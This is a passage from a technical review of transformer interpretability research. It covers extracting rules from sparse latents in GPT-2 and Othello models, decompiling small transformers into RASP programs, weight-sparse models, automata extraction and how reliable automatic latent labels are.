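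Friedman and colleagues treat each head separately, so when attention superposition spreads an operation over several heads, their method gives a partial rule for each head. They also leave out the feed-forward layers. This omission doesn't affect the F1 scores, because the rules start from latents measured at the head's own input, but it matters when someone wants to replace those latents with conditions on the text. First-layer latents correspond closely to tokens, but a latent in layer 8 depends on feed-forward computations that the method has no rules for.

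### Rules about an Othello board

*Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) uses a setting where the predicates are easier to define. Zhang trained a six-layer transformer on 5.7 million random games of 6×6 Othello. When a position has *k* legal moves, 99.62% of the model's top *k* predictions are legal. He then trained a transcoder for each feed-forward layer and an SAE for the residual stream after each layer, each with 8,192 latents. Inserting any one of these into the model lowered this accuracy by at most 0.33 percentage points.

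Zhang wrote about 700 yes-or-no predicates by hand. They cover whose piece is on each square, which pieces the last move flipped, the six most recent moves, the number of legal moves and similar facts. He then fitted decision trees to predict when each latent is active. He limited the trees to a depth of ten questions and, for each latent, kept the shallowest tree that reached an F1 of 0.99, or the best one he found if none did.

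Many first-layer latents have very simple rules. One is active until someone plays position 8, and another until someone plays position 22 or 27. A second-layer latent roughly detects the endgame. The rule "at least 28 pieces are on the board and fewer than three moves are legal" predicts when it is active with an F1 of 0.96.

Zhang emphasises the share of latents with an F1 above 0.99, which falls steeply with depth. His counts also give the share above 0.90, which follows a different pattern:

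| Layer | Transcoder: above 0.99 | Transcoder: above 0.90 | SAE: above 0.99 | SAE: above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.1% | 84.9% | 35.8% | 50.2% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 75.7% | 28.2% | 61.1% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 67.5% | 20.7% | 63.8% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 48.7% | 15.4% | 63.5% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 57.6% | 10.2% | 59.1% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 70.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |

In the transcoders, the share above 0.90 falls until layer 3 and then recovers. In the SAEs, it rises at first and falls clearly only in the last layer. So unlike nearly perfect rules, fairly good ones don't become rare with depth. The loss of nearly perfect rules is still a serious problem for extraction, because errors can accumulate when rules depend on one another. Even rule sets that pass the 0.99 threshold can predict many false activations, because Zhang balanced active and inactive examples. A rule set passes if it has 99% recall and is wrong on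 1% of inactive positions, but for a latent that is active in 1% of positions, half of its predicted activations would be false.

The fall isn't due to latents that do nothing. Zhang removed the least active transcoder latents until accuracy began to drop. About half of the 291 latents left in the first layer had nearly perfect rules, compared with two of 800 in the last layer.

A tree with a high F1 score can still be hard to read. In layer 4, 74% of the latents that Zhang counts as interpretable need trees five to ten questions deep, and a tree ten questions deep can have 1,024 branches. He describes most of the moderately good trees in the last layer as too deep and complex for a person to understand.

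### Do the rules predict interventions?

To test whether the model uses these latents, Zhang changed some of them during a 32-move game and checked whether the predictions changed as the rules implied.

In the clearest case, the last move was to position 32. Zhang swapped the activations of two first-layer latents, "the move is 32" and "the move is 18", and the model then predicted as if the move had been to 18. The probability of moves legal only after 32 fell from 12.7% to 0.2%, and the probability of the one move legal only after 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%.

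Changing the model's representation of the board was harder. Zhang switched off nine latents in layer 4 whose rules mention an opponent's piece on position 8. The probability of a move that is legal only without that piece rose from 0.02% to 7.4%, but the probability of moves legal only with it fell slightly, from 25.7% to 21.8%. The same change in layers 2 and 3 had almost no effect, perhaps because other latents or later layers made up for it.

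In another test, switching off an active latent raised the total probability of legal moves from 75% to 91%. An eight-question rule described nearly perfectly when this latent was active, but the rule would not have revealed that the latent was making the model's predictions worse at that point in the game.

The interventions, four on transcoders and two on SAEs, show that some extracted rules describe parts the model uses. Zhang chose latents with clear rules and tested them all in the same game, so the results are weak evidence about the latents that the trees describe badly.

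### Are sparse latents better than neurons?

Singh and colleagues had earlier fitted decision trees to the raw neurons of OthelloGPT, which plays on the standard 8×8 board. Each tree used at most four tests in a row, on the contents of each square, the last move and the pieces it flipped. The 45% of layer-5 neurons mentioned earlier are those whose tree explains more than 70% of the variance in their activation (R² above 0.7).

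This R² of 0.7 to 0.8 isn't comparable with Zhang's F1 scores of 0.99, although he contrasts the two and attributes much of the difference to polysemantic neurons. Suppose a unit is on half the time, and its activation when on is equally likely to be 1 or 3. A rule that predicts perfectly when the unit is on has an F1 of 1. The same rule explains only 67% of the variance, because it doesn't distinguish 1 from 3, so the unit would fail Singh and colleagues' test. The studies also differ in the model, the size of the board, the predicates and the depth of the trees. Measuring how much sparse latents help would require fitting the same trees to neurons and latents in one network.

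Singh and colleagues went further than Zhang in one respect, by replacing neurons with their trees. They replaced the well-described neurons in several layers at once, except the last layer. The model still predicted legal moves accurately, whereas replacing the same neurons with their average activations badly damaged its performance. So the trees preserve much of what these neurons contribute, including the size of their activations. But the network did not run on rules alone, because the other neurons stayed in place.

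They also tested individual rules. For each square, they chose two patterns of pieces that make a move there legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row. They switched off the neurons whose trees respond to one of the patterns. The probability of the move fell by 5.7 percentage points when that pattern made it legal, and by 3.1 points when the other pattern did. The neurons are therefore partly specific to their rules, but the model evidently has other ways to find the same legal moves.

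### Why does the fit get worse with depth?

Rules may fit badly in later layers because the units are poor, because the vocabulary lacks a predicate they need, or because the computation has no short rule. The rules in the two main studies cover different amounts of computation, which helps to separate these explanations. Friedman and colleagues' rules cover one step, from latents at a head's input to latents at its output. Zhang's rules go from the board to a latent, so they have to cover every layer in between.

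This difference alone could produce a steep fall in Zhang's results. If every layer combined just two conditions from the layer before, a latent in the sixth layer could depend on 2⁶, or 64, conditions on the board, but a path through a tree of depth ten can check at most ten. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) describes the same growth in exact translations of transformers into programs, whose size before simplification grows exponentially with the number of layers. Each layer of Zhang's model might therefore apply short rules to the layer below, even though the latents have no short rules in terms of the board. Conditions accumulating across layers can't explain the fall in GPT-2 in the same way, because the rules there never span more than one layer.

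A lack of human-readable predicates can't explain the fall in GPT-2 either, because Friedman and colleagues use latents as conditions, and these don't need names to appear in a rule. The input dictionary may still lack the latents that a head relies on, but that would be a problem with the units.

For Othello, Zhang argues that vocabulary is the main obstacle. He compared each tree with a random forest, which combines 100 trees and can represent more complicated rules. If a forest with the same predicates also fails, he reasons, the predicates are inadequate:

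| F1 above 0.90 for | Transcoder latents | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| Both the tree and the forest | 70.9% | 70.3% |
| Only the forest | 13.3% | 7.7% |
| Neither | 13.1% | 20.0% |

This comparison uses a threshold of 0.90, so it doesn't address the fall that Zhang emphasises, which occurs at 0.99. In the last transcoder layer, 69% of latents have trees that score between these thresholds, and the comparison doesn't show what it would take to fit them better. It also seems to use a different scoring procedure, since only about 50% of SAE latents exceed 0.90 in Zhang's main results.

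In this game, it is also hard to tell whether a forest fails because the vocabulary lacks a predicate or because the rule is too long to learn. The predicates already describe every square, so any latent that depends only on the current board has some rule in terms of them, though it may be very long. For example, a move to an empty corner of a 6×6 board is legal if it traps between one and four opposing pieces along any of three lines. Writing that out takes 12 patterns of pieces, or a single predicate, "this corner is a legal move". A forest might fail on a latent that tracks this because 12 patterns are hard to learn, and adding the predicate would solve the problem.

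Some evidence suggests that predicates of this kind would help. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) trained linear probes on layer 5 of OthelloGPT. The probes distinguished legal moves from illegal ones, and also distinguished moves onto occupied squares, moves that trap no pieces and moves out of turn. Each of these is a short condition in the language of the game. Like other probe results, this shows that the model's activations contain the information. Adding the conditions to Zhang's vocabulary would show whether they describe individual latents.

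Research on language models also suggests that a fixed vocabulary is part of the problem. Descriptions of latents in ordinary language, which can express almost any predicate, don't get steadily worse with depth. In Gemma 2 9B, *SAEExplainer* (2026) found that descriptions were best 30% of the way through the model and worse in the middle. In later layers, descriptions of what activates a latent recovered to scores above 80%, while descriptions of its effect on the output kept getting worse. *From Input to Output* (2026), however, found that descriptions of when latents are active were most reliable in the first layer. But known predicates can remain easy to find. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026), classifiers that identified parts of speech from a few latents did about equally well at every depth. These tests are more forgiving than an F1 threshold of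 0.99.

Poor units probably contribute too. Zhang trained his dictionaries to preserve the model's final predictions rather than each layer's output, and the same choice made Bushnaq and colleagues' transcoders much less repeatable. His dictionaries also contain redundant latents, including 29 duplicates of one that detects an almost full board. In his last layer, the average number of active transcoder latents rises from 30 to 228, so the code there is no longer very sparse. These problems weaken Zhang's argument that his dictionaries preserve the model's accuracy so well that any remaining complexity must belong to the model. Retraining the dictionaries with new random seeds would show which rules reappear.

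In language models, *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) found that adding adjectives before a noun switches off about half of the noun's latents in deeper layers. Rules built on those latents would fail for many ordinary phrases. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that in the late layers of 13 transcoders, about half of all activations came from latents that closely match a single neuron. Other latents varied more between training runs, so rules about them may partly describe the dictionary rather than the model. But matches with neurons were rare in early layers, where Friedman and colleagues' and Zhang's rules fit best, so a poor match with neurons is unlikely to explain why rules fit worse in deeper layers.

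Singh and colleagues' results also count against a general decline. Their rule-like neurons are concentrated in layers 5 and 6 of OthelloGPT, which find legal moves, while the earlier layers compute the board state in a more distributed way. In Zhang's model, by contrast, the first layer has the clearest rules. The models differ, but a plausible reason for the contrast is that sparse latents help most where many simple facts about the board are distributed across neurons. Some neurons in later layers may already match a pattern in the game, so a dictionary has less to improve there.

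OthelloGPT's last layer is the best candidate for a computation with no short yes-or-no rule. Singh and colleagues left it out because simple rules don't describe it well. Earlier work suggested that this layer helps spread probability evenly over the legal moves, which requires adjusting many scores by the right amounts. On-or-off conditions are poorly suited to that task, whichever units the rules are written over.

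Even when only a forest describes a latent well, the latent may follow a fairly short rule. Zhang inspected one in layer 4 for which the tree scored 0.89 and the forest 1.00. By his account, the latent requires at least four conditions to hold together. It was active in only 50 examples, so the tree may have missed the rule for lack of data.

In GPT-2, part of the drop in fit at higher layers may come from the form of the rules. Friedman and colleagues scored only skip-gram rules, while distractors became more common in higher layers. Adding absence rules and conditions with several latents per token would show how much of the drop comes from leaving them out. The attention patterns don't seem to become harder to describe. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) used a language model to write short Python programs that predict where each head attends, and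 in GPT-2 the programs generally fit later layers better than earlier ones. But the programs predict only where a head attends, and many of the heads they fit best mostly attend to the first token and contribute little. Friedman and colleagues' rules also have to predict what a head copies, which depends on latents built by earlier layers.

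## When can a whole transformer be turned into a short program?

Each of the rules for GPT-2 and Othello describes one latent. A description of a whole transformer also has to cover how its parts work together. A program suits this better than a list of if-then rules because one line of code can apply to every token at every position.

### A language that mirrors the transformer

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. A program starts from two sequences, the input tokens and their positions, and builds new sequences of the same length:

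- An elementwise operation computes something at each position separately, like a feed-forward layer.
- "Select" marks the pairs of positions that meet a condition, like the query-key part of an attention head.
- "Aggregate" averages a sequence over the marked positions, like the output-value part.

For example, two lines reverse a word:

```
flip = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
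```

For "hey", positions 0, 1 and 2 select positions 2, 1 and 0, so the output is "yeh". Computing the length takes a separate attention step, so the program needs two layers. When Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on this task, two-layer models averaged 99.9% accuracy and one-layer models averaged 23.1%.

A trained model may still use a different program from the one a person would write. In one model trained to reverse sequences, the first head attended more strongly to the last position, whereas the RASP program computes length by attending equally to all positions. The RASP program for sorting needs two layers, but one-layer models reached 99.0% accuracy, apparently by counting how often each token appears.

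Turning a program into a transformer is fairly easy. The compiler Tracr (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) converts RASP programs into transformer weights. It gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, at right angles to all the others, so nothing is in superposition. A program that computes the fraction of earlier tokens equal to "x" takes 14 dimensions, 12 of them for the input.

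Lindner and colleagues then compressed such models by training one matrix that maps the residual stream to fewer dimensions, while keeping all the other weights fixed. The "x" program worked about as well with six dimensions as with 14. In an eight-dimensional version, the important variables mostly kept their own dimensions, the unneeded ones disappeared, and the position variables overlapped, much as in Elhage and colleagues' toy models.

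A compressed version of a compiled sorting model also stayed almost perfectly accurate. But its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's, even though it was trained to match them at every layer. The original used one dimension for each possible target position, while the compressed model seemed to store the target as a single number. So a model can produce the same answers as a program but encode the program's variables differently, even when researchers wrote the program themselves.

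### Rewriting a trained transformer exactly

Recovering a program from trained weights is harder. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, by Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, describes a method that rewrites a small transformer as a very long program and then shortens it. The programs are in a dialect of RASP that uses softmax attention, as real transformers do.

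The rewriting starts from the fact that the first layer's input has a known meaning. Let $t_i$ be a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks the token at position $i$, and let $p_i$ mark the position in the same way. The stream is then $x_i = E t_i + P p_i$, where the columns of $E$ and $P$ are the vectors for each token and position. If $W$ is a head's query-key matrix, its attention score expands into four terms:

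$$x_i^{\top} W x_j = t_i^{\top}(E^{\top} W E)\,t_j + t_i^{\top}(E^{\top} W P)\,p_j + p_i^{\top}(P^{\top} W E)\,t_j + p_i^{\top}(P^{\top} W P)\,p_j.$$

Each matrix in brackets is a table with labelled rows and columns. In $E^{\top} W E$, the entry for "a" and "b" shows how strongly a current token "a" attends to an earlier token "b". The stream's own dimensions no longer appear, so rotating them and adjusting $W$ to match would leave every table unchanged.

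Because the features are the tokens and positions themselves, nobody has to discover which directions mean something, which avoids much of the trouble with superposition. One of the decompiled models copies sequences of up to 150 different tokens and has only 64 dimensions, so its token vectors have to overlap. The overlap causes interference, but this appears as unwanted numbers in tables whose labels are already known.

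The same expansion continues through later layers. When a head averages over earlier positions, it produces a weighted average of the $t_j$, which lists how much of its attention went to each token in the vocabulary. This list becomes a new variable with one labelled entry per token, and the head's output-value matrix moves into the tables that later layers use. Feed-forward layers are an exception because their outputs remain vectors in the model's hidden space until someone finds a readable replacement.

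Layer normalisation, the rescaling step, is also an obstacle because it divides the stream by its standard deviation. The standard deviation depends on everything in the stream, so the terms no longer separate. Huang and colleagues replace it with a learned constant. They prove that the program is exactly equivalent to the model if this replacement changes nothing, but in practice they accept a small loss of agreement.

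### Why the program gets so long

The exact program needs a separate variable for each path through the attention heads. With four heads in a layer, every existing variable stays in the stream and each head adds an averaged version of it, so the number of variables grows fivefold. Huang and colleagues also try to split each feed-forward layer into separate functions of single variables, which are easier to read, and this doubles the number again. Each head then needs a line for every pair of variables it could compare. Their formula gives these totals for models with four heads per layer:

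| Layers | Variables | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 56 |
| 2 | 200 | 2,016 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 165,616 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 16,201,616 |

Splitting the feed-forward layers is an approximation, because a function of a sum is generally not a sum of separate functions. If the layers stay whole, the four-layer program has 331,700 lines, but the line count still grows exponentially. For GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, the formula with splitting gives about 6 × 10³² lines.

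Huang and colleagues therefore prune in stages instead of writing out the full program. They first prune connections between whole attention heads and feed-forward layers, each of which represents many lines. Then they expand what is left into separate paths, prune those, and finally prune the pairs of variables that each head compares. Each connection has a learned probability of being kept, and a learned constant replaces the value of any connection that is removed. Training balances agreement with the original model against the number of connections kept.

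The next step replaces the remaining tables with simple templates wherever the program still matches the model well enough. One template has ones on the diagonal and means "the two are equal". Another has ones one place off the diagonal and means "one position earlier". One template for feed-forward layers keeps only the largest entry of a list.

Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program gives the same answers as the model on at least 90% of inputs. This is a strict fidelity score, because a single disagreement at any scored position makes the whole input count as a mismatch. Among the successful programs for a model, they choose the shortest.

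### Two extracted programs

One task is to find the most frequent token in a sequence. The program for a model with four layers of four heads shrank from 16,201,616 lines to three:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(a1)
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The empty selector in the first line means the head attends equally to all positions. For the input "b a b c b", ignoring the markers at either end, `a1` contains 0.6 for "b" and 0.2 each for "a" and "c". The second line turns these shares into scores, so the most frequent token gets the highest score. A one-layer model trained on the same task gave an equivalent program.

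The program for copying a sequence of different tokens has two attention steps. The first stores the preceding token at each position. The second finds the position whose stored token matches the current token, and copies the token at that position. Suppose the sequence is "14 23 6 9" and the model has so far repeated "14 23". The current token is 23, and 23 is stored at the position of 6, so the model outputs 6. The program also has special rules for the start and end markers, which produce the first token and stop the copying.

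This is the induction mechanism described earlier, which the method found without anyone looking for it. The example also shows how much shorter a program can be than a list of rules without variables. With 150 possible tokens, the same behaviour would take 22,350 rules of the form "if '23 6' appeared earlier and the current token is 23, then output 6", one for each ordered pair of different tokens.

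Both programs are unusually tidy. Across the published programs, templates replaced only 34% of the select operations, 30% of the operations that produce output scores, and 19% of the feed-forward operations. A person has to interpret the rest, but labelled tables usually make this manageable. In the sorting program, for example, the main table has its highest values where the earlier token is slightly larger than the current one, so the head finds the next number in order.

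The programs show what is sufficient for the behaviour, but they may omit some of what the model does. If several heads computed the same average, pruning would keep one and discard the others. Huang and colleagues also retrain the constants and the split feed-forward functions to match the original, so some of the agreement comes from fitting rather than translation. Testing whether the program predicts the effect of damaging a particular head would give better evidence of faithfulness.

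### Which models have short programs?

Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They expected to find short programs only in models that still worked on the longer inputs, because a general algorithm should carry over to new lengths and a collection of special cases probably would not.

The results mostly fit this idea. On eight of the 11 algorithmic tasks, at least one model generalised to longer inputs, and the method decompiled such a model for each of the eight. The other tasks involved 17 simple formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. Models generalised on 14 of these languages, and the method worked for nine of the 14. The method failed on every model in this main set that did not generalise.

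The failures on the other five languages seem to come partly from the method, because replacing the standard deviation with a constant changed those models' answers too much. One of the five is the language of correctly nested brackets up to depth 3. The method decompiled models for depths 2, 4 and 12, so a short program for depth 3 surely exists, though that model may not use it.

The link with generalisation is also weaker than the main results suggest. When Huang and colleagues trained ten more models per task from different random seeds, the method decompiled two models that had failed to generalise on one task, but could not decompile three that had generalised on another. Models that don't generalise are also harder to decompile under this test because the program has to reproduce their erratic answers on long inputs. Huang and colleagues therefore took six models that were almost perfect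 on short inputs but poor on long ones, and looked for programs that matched them only on short inputs. The method could then decompile three of the six. The other three apparently use some complicated method to answer short inputs correctly.

All of these models are tiny, with at most four layers and 256 dimensions, and each learned a single task. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model has a simple RASP program, because its training data are so varied. Weiss and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they did not expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP. The arithmetic neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found, with their many partial rules, also look more like the models on which decompilation failed than the ones on which it worked.

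The technique would also be hard to apply to a large language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single table for pairs of tokens has 2.5 billion entries. More importantly, copying and sorting can be described naturally in terms of tokens and positions, but a language model relies on unlabeled features that its feed-forward layers have to compute, such as "mentions a Canadian city". Superposition causes little trouble in the copying model because the features are known in advance, whereas in the middle layers of a language model, finding the features is most of the difficulty.

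Huang and colleagues are more hopeful about parts of language models. Induction heads in real models do much the same thing as the copying program, so other narrow tasks may also have short programs. Nobody has yet tested this with their method.

### Building models that are easier to read

Another option is to prevent the spreading during training. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained transformers that convert exactly into Python. Each variable has its own slot in the residual stream. A head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value, attends to a single token, and writes its result to a new slot. It matches queries to keys using a table that gives one matching key for each possible query. Each feed-forward layer is a lookup table over a few variables. During training, the model samples from these discrete choices, gradually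 less randomly, until each choice is fixed.

These constraints meet nearly all the assumptions of decompositional extraction, since every part has a stated condition and depends on few inputs, and the steps compose without error. On short inputs of 8 or 16 tokens, the programs exceeded 99% accuracy on five of seven algorithmic tasks and reached 98.4% and 75.7% on the other two. They fell further behind standard transformers as inputs grew longer and vocabularies larger, trailing by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. Friedman and colleagues mainly blame the training method. For many of these tasks, a person could write a perfect program within the same constraints, but training doesn't find it.

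The programs can also be hard to read. One that sorts up to eight tokens is about 300 lines long, not counting the final weights. Its first head checks for a 1 when filling early positions and a 4 when filling later ones, and raises the score of whichever it finds. Many partial rules like this combine to give over 99% accuracy. So even without superposition, training can produce many heuristics instead of a short algorithm. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* found a short sorting program in an ordinary transformer. Together, these results suggest that discrete parts are neither necessary nor sufficient for a short program. Later work such as *Weights to Code* (2026) uses another architecture designed for extraction, the Discrete Transformer.

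Forcing most of a model's weights to be zero is a looser constraint, and it scales better. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code this way, keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after each training step. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few dimensions, so the model has little opportunity to spread a concept across many dimensions.

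Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to end a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could do it with everything else held at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so it was necessary as well as sufficient for the task.

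The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, whether single or double, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value from that position. This is close to a complete rule with readable predicates. The components involved have only 41 connections to the rest of the network.

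Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and checks whether the result is high enough. From this, Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long nested list would dilute the average and make the model close only one bracket. It did, and similarly capable ordinary models made the same mistake. That is much stronger evidence for a rule than agreement on typical inputs. (The decompiled program for brackets up to depth 4 also uses averages, but it compares them with the share of attention on the start marker, which shrinks at the same rate as the input grows.)

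Models with sparse weights, however, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, and at a fixed total size, sparser models predict less well. Gao and colleagues found it difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They interpreted three of the simplest-looking circuits by hand, which took about a day's work each. In more complex tasks, concepts were still partly spread over several units, and some features carried information in how strongly they were active, which a yes-or-no condition would lose.

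*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later gave the approach some support, reporting that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. But a readable model built from scratch doesn't explain the opaque one that people already use. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps between their activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the map to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The results are promising but cover only two features in a four-layer model.

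### Extracting an automaton from behaviour

A pedagogical method avoids the spreading. For formal languages, it naturally produces a finite automaton, which reads one symbol at a time and can be far more compact than if-then rules. DeepRED needed 128 rules for parity, but an automaton needs only two states, "odd so far" and "even so far", and works for inputs of any length.

*Automata Extraction from Transformers* (Zhang, Wei and Sun, 2024) extracts automata from transformers that classify strings by whether they belong to a language. It uses L\*, a classic algorithm that learns an automaton through two kinds of queries. The first kind checks whether a particular string belongs to the language, which can be read directly from the transformer's output. The second checks whether the current guess at the automaton is completely right, and should return a counterexample if it is wrong.

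The transformer can't answer this second kind of question, so Zhang and colleagues compare the guessed automaton with an approximation of the transformer instead. To build it, they treat the last layer's vector for each string as the model's state after reading that string, then approximate how this state changes when the string gets one symbol longer. This method uses that one internal vector but ignores the heads, neurons and layers that produced it.

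Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the changes of state are only a "simulation". Their transformers read the whole string at once and never move from one state to the next. For example, an automaton for brackets nested up to depth 4 tracks the current depth, going up one state for each opening bracket and down one for each closing bracket. The program that Huang and colleagues extracted instead averages over all the brackets so far and compares the totals. Both give the same answer about which strings are correct, but only the program gives any information about what the attention head does or what would happen if someone removed it.

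## Can the recovered features be named as human-readable predicates?

A rule that mentions "latent 12,850" is no easier to read than one that mentions a neuron. Zhang avoided this problem in Othello by hand-writing roughly 700 predicates, and the decompiled programs don't have it because their conditions concern only tokens and positions. Dictionaries for large language models can have millions of latents, too many for people to label, so researchers usually have another language model write the labels.

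### How automatic labelling works

Bills and colleagues introduced the standard method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), which used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. It has three steps:

1. Run the network on a large body of text and collect the excerpts that activate a unit most strongly.
2. Show these excerpts to a language model and ask for a short description of what activates the unit.
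3. Give a language model only the description, and have it predict the unit's activations on other excerpts.

Bills and colleagues scored labels by simulation. The model uses the label to estimate the activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between the estimated and real activations. Later work added tests that take less compute. In detection, the model predicts only whether the unit is active anywhere in an excerpt. In fuzzing, the model judges whether the marked tokens in an excerpt fit the label.

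Recent scores for feature labels are moderate. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) labelled SAE latents in Pythia-160M and tested the labels on four bodies of text. Average simulation scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 (chance is 0), and average detection scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.69 (chance is 0.5). The scores of individual latents were much less stable. When the researchers drew new random examples from the same text, the ten latents with the best simulation scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as expected by chance. Someone who built rules only from the best-labelled latents would therefore choose different latents after each draw.

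A good score may also be weak evidence that the label is accurate. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of labelled latents. The software that builds these tests marks an average of 1.9 tokens in excerpts where the latent is active and 3.6 where it isn't. A rule that counts the marks without using the label reached 97% accuracy, compared with 84% for the language models that were given the label. This rule requires the number of marks in the inactive excerpts, but a version without that information still reached 90% on new latents.

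Chen found no sign that the language models were counting marks, so the labels may still be good. But 84% accuracy is weak evidence for a label if a rule that doesn't use the label can do better. A fairer test on 49 latents used ordinary passages without these cues. The correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.33 with the real labels and 0.01 with shuffled ones. The labels therefore carry information, but they leave most of the variation in activation unexplained.

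Intruder detection doesn't use labels. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) took four excerpts that activate a latent and one that doesn't, and asked a judge to find the odd one out. They did the task themselves for 56 latents in a small language model and were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same latents had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs, so language models can do this judging at scale.

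This is encouraging, but recognising a pattern in four examples is easier than stating it. A demanding test for a set of predicates is to replace each latent's real activation with the one its description predicts, and see whether the network still works. Paulo and Belrose report trying this in earlier work, with mostly negative results.

### Testing a label as a predicate

A predicate has to be true whenever the unit is active and false whenever it isn't. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4's labels against this standard. They sampled 300 neurons from the 0.6% whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each, they had a language model write sentences that fit the label, and searched a large body of text for other sentences that activate the neuron.

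Precision was 0.64, meaning the neuron was active on 64% of the sentences that fit its label. Recall was 0.50, so half of the sentences that activated the neuron did not fit its label. For example, a neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but inactive on "Thursday" in another, and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia. Among these neurons, higher simulation scores did not go with better precision and recall (the correlation was −0.1).

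Huang and colleagues explain how a poor label can get a perfect simulation score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but is labeled "the years 2000 and 2001". The simulation test uses five excerpts with strong activations and five random ones. If "2001" appears in 1% of excerpts, the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts contains it is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. The test will usually miss the error, even though half of the label is wrong.

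They also looked for causal effects. For a label about years, they gave the model prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and copied in the neuron's activation from a prompt with a different year. If the neuron carried the year, the answer should have changed to match. They found little or no evidence of such effects for any label. A year may be spread over many neurons, which would explain this result, but combining neurons didn't help much either. A linear probe on the 16 neurons with the most similar labels reached an F1 score of 0.73, and one on 16 random neurons reached 0.69.

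Neither precision nor recall is enough on its own to score a label, because a label that is far too broad can have high recall and one that is far too narrow can have high precision. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) compared scoring methods on neurons whose correct concepts are known, such as the output neurons of a classifier. It measured how reliably each method scored correct labels above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Recall alone reached 0.67 and precision alone 0.80.

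SAE latents should be easier to label than neurons, and their labels are now evaluated more often by simulation, detection and fuzzing than by this kind of test. However, a good label for a latent still falls short of a usable predicate for four reasons.

### Strong examples hide the weak ones

A label based on a latent's strongest activations may not fit the rest. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment, people found the intruder 78% of the time among the strongest activations, and accuracy was up to 20 percentage points lower among the weakest.

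Paulo and Belrose also tested whether a latent means the same thing at every strength. All five excerpts in this version activated the latent, but one came from a different part of its range. If a latent tracked a single yes-or-no property, weak and strong examples would look alike, and a judge would find the odd one no more often than chance, which is 20%. Given four strong examples and one weak one, Llama 3.1 70B found the weak one 51% of the time. They conclude that most latents can't both be binary and have a single meaning.

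Llama did worse than chance, at around 13%, at finding a strong example among weak ones. If a graded property, such as how formal a text is, explained part of the previous result, this task should have been just as easy. Strong examples probably share an obvious pattern while weak ones have little in common, in which case a label for the strong examples would be wrong about much of the latent's range.

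Showing the labelling model only active examples also hides exceptions, such as the word "twitter", which switched off the latent for web addresses in GPT-2. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a more careful procedure. It gives the labelling model up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the range of non-zero activations. It then tests the label on excerpts that include up to 50 where the labelled latent is inactive but one with a similar direction is active. If a "Toronto" latent has absorbed part of the "Canadian city" latent, their directions will be similar, so the test of the "Canadian city" label is likely to include texts about Toronto and reveal the exception.

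Even complete examples may not help if the labelling model looks for the wrong kind of pattern. Bushnaq and colleagues found two query components that tend to be active just after the first token of a text, whatever the words are. Their automatic labels did not capture this pattern, presumably because the meaning of the words is more prominent in a list of excerpts than their position.

### A cut-off changes the rule

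A latent's activation is a number, so a yes-or-no predicate needs a cut-off. Suppose we test a latent on 100 texts that mention a Canadian city, 100 other texts about Canada and many unrelated texts, and get these counts:

| Activation, as a share of the maximum | Mentions a Canadian city | Otherwise about Canada | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 or more | 40 | 5 | 0 |
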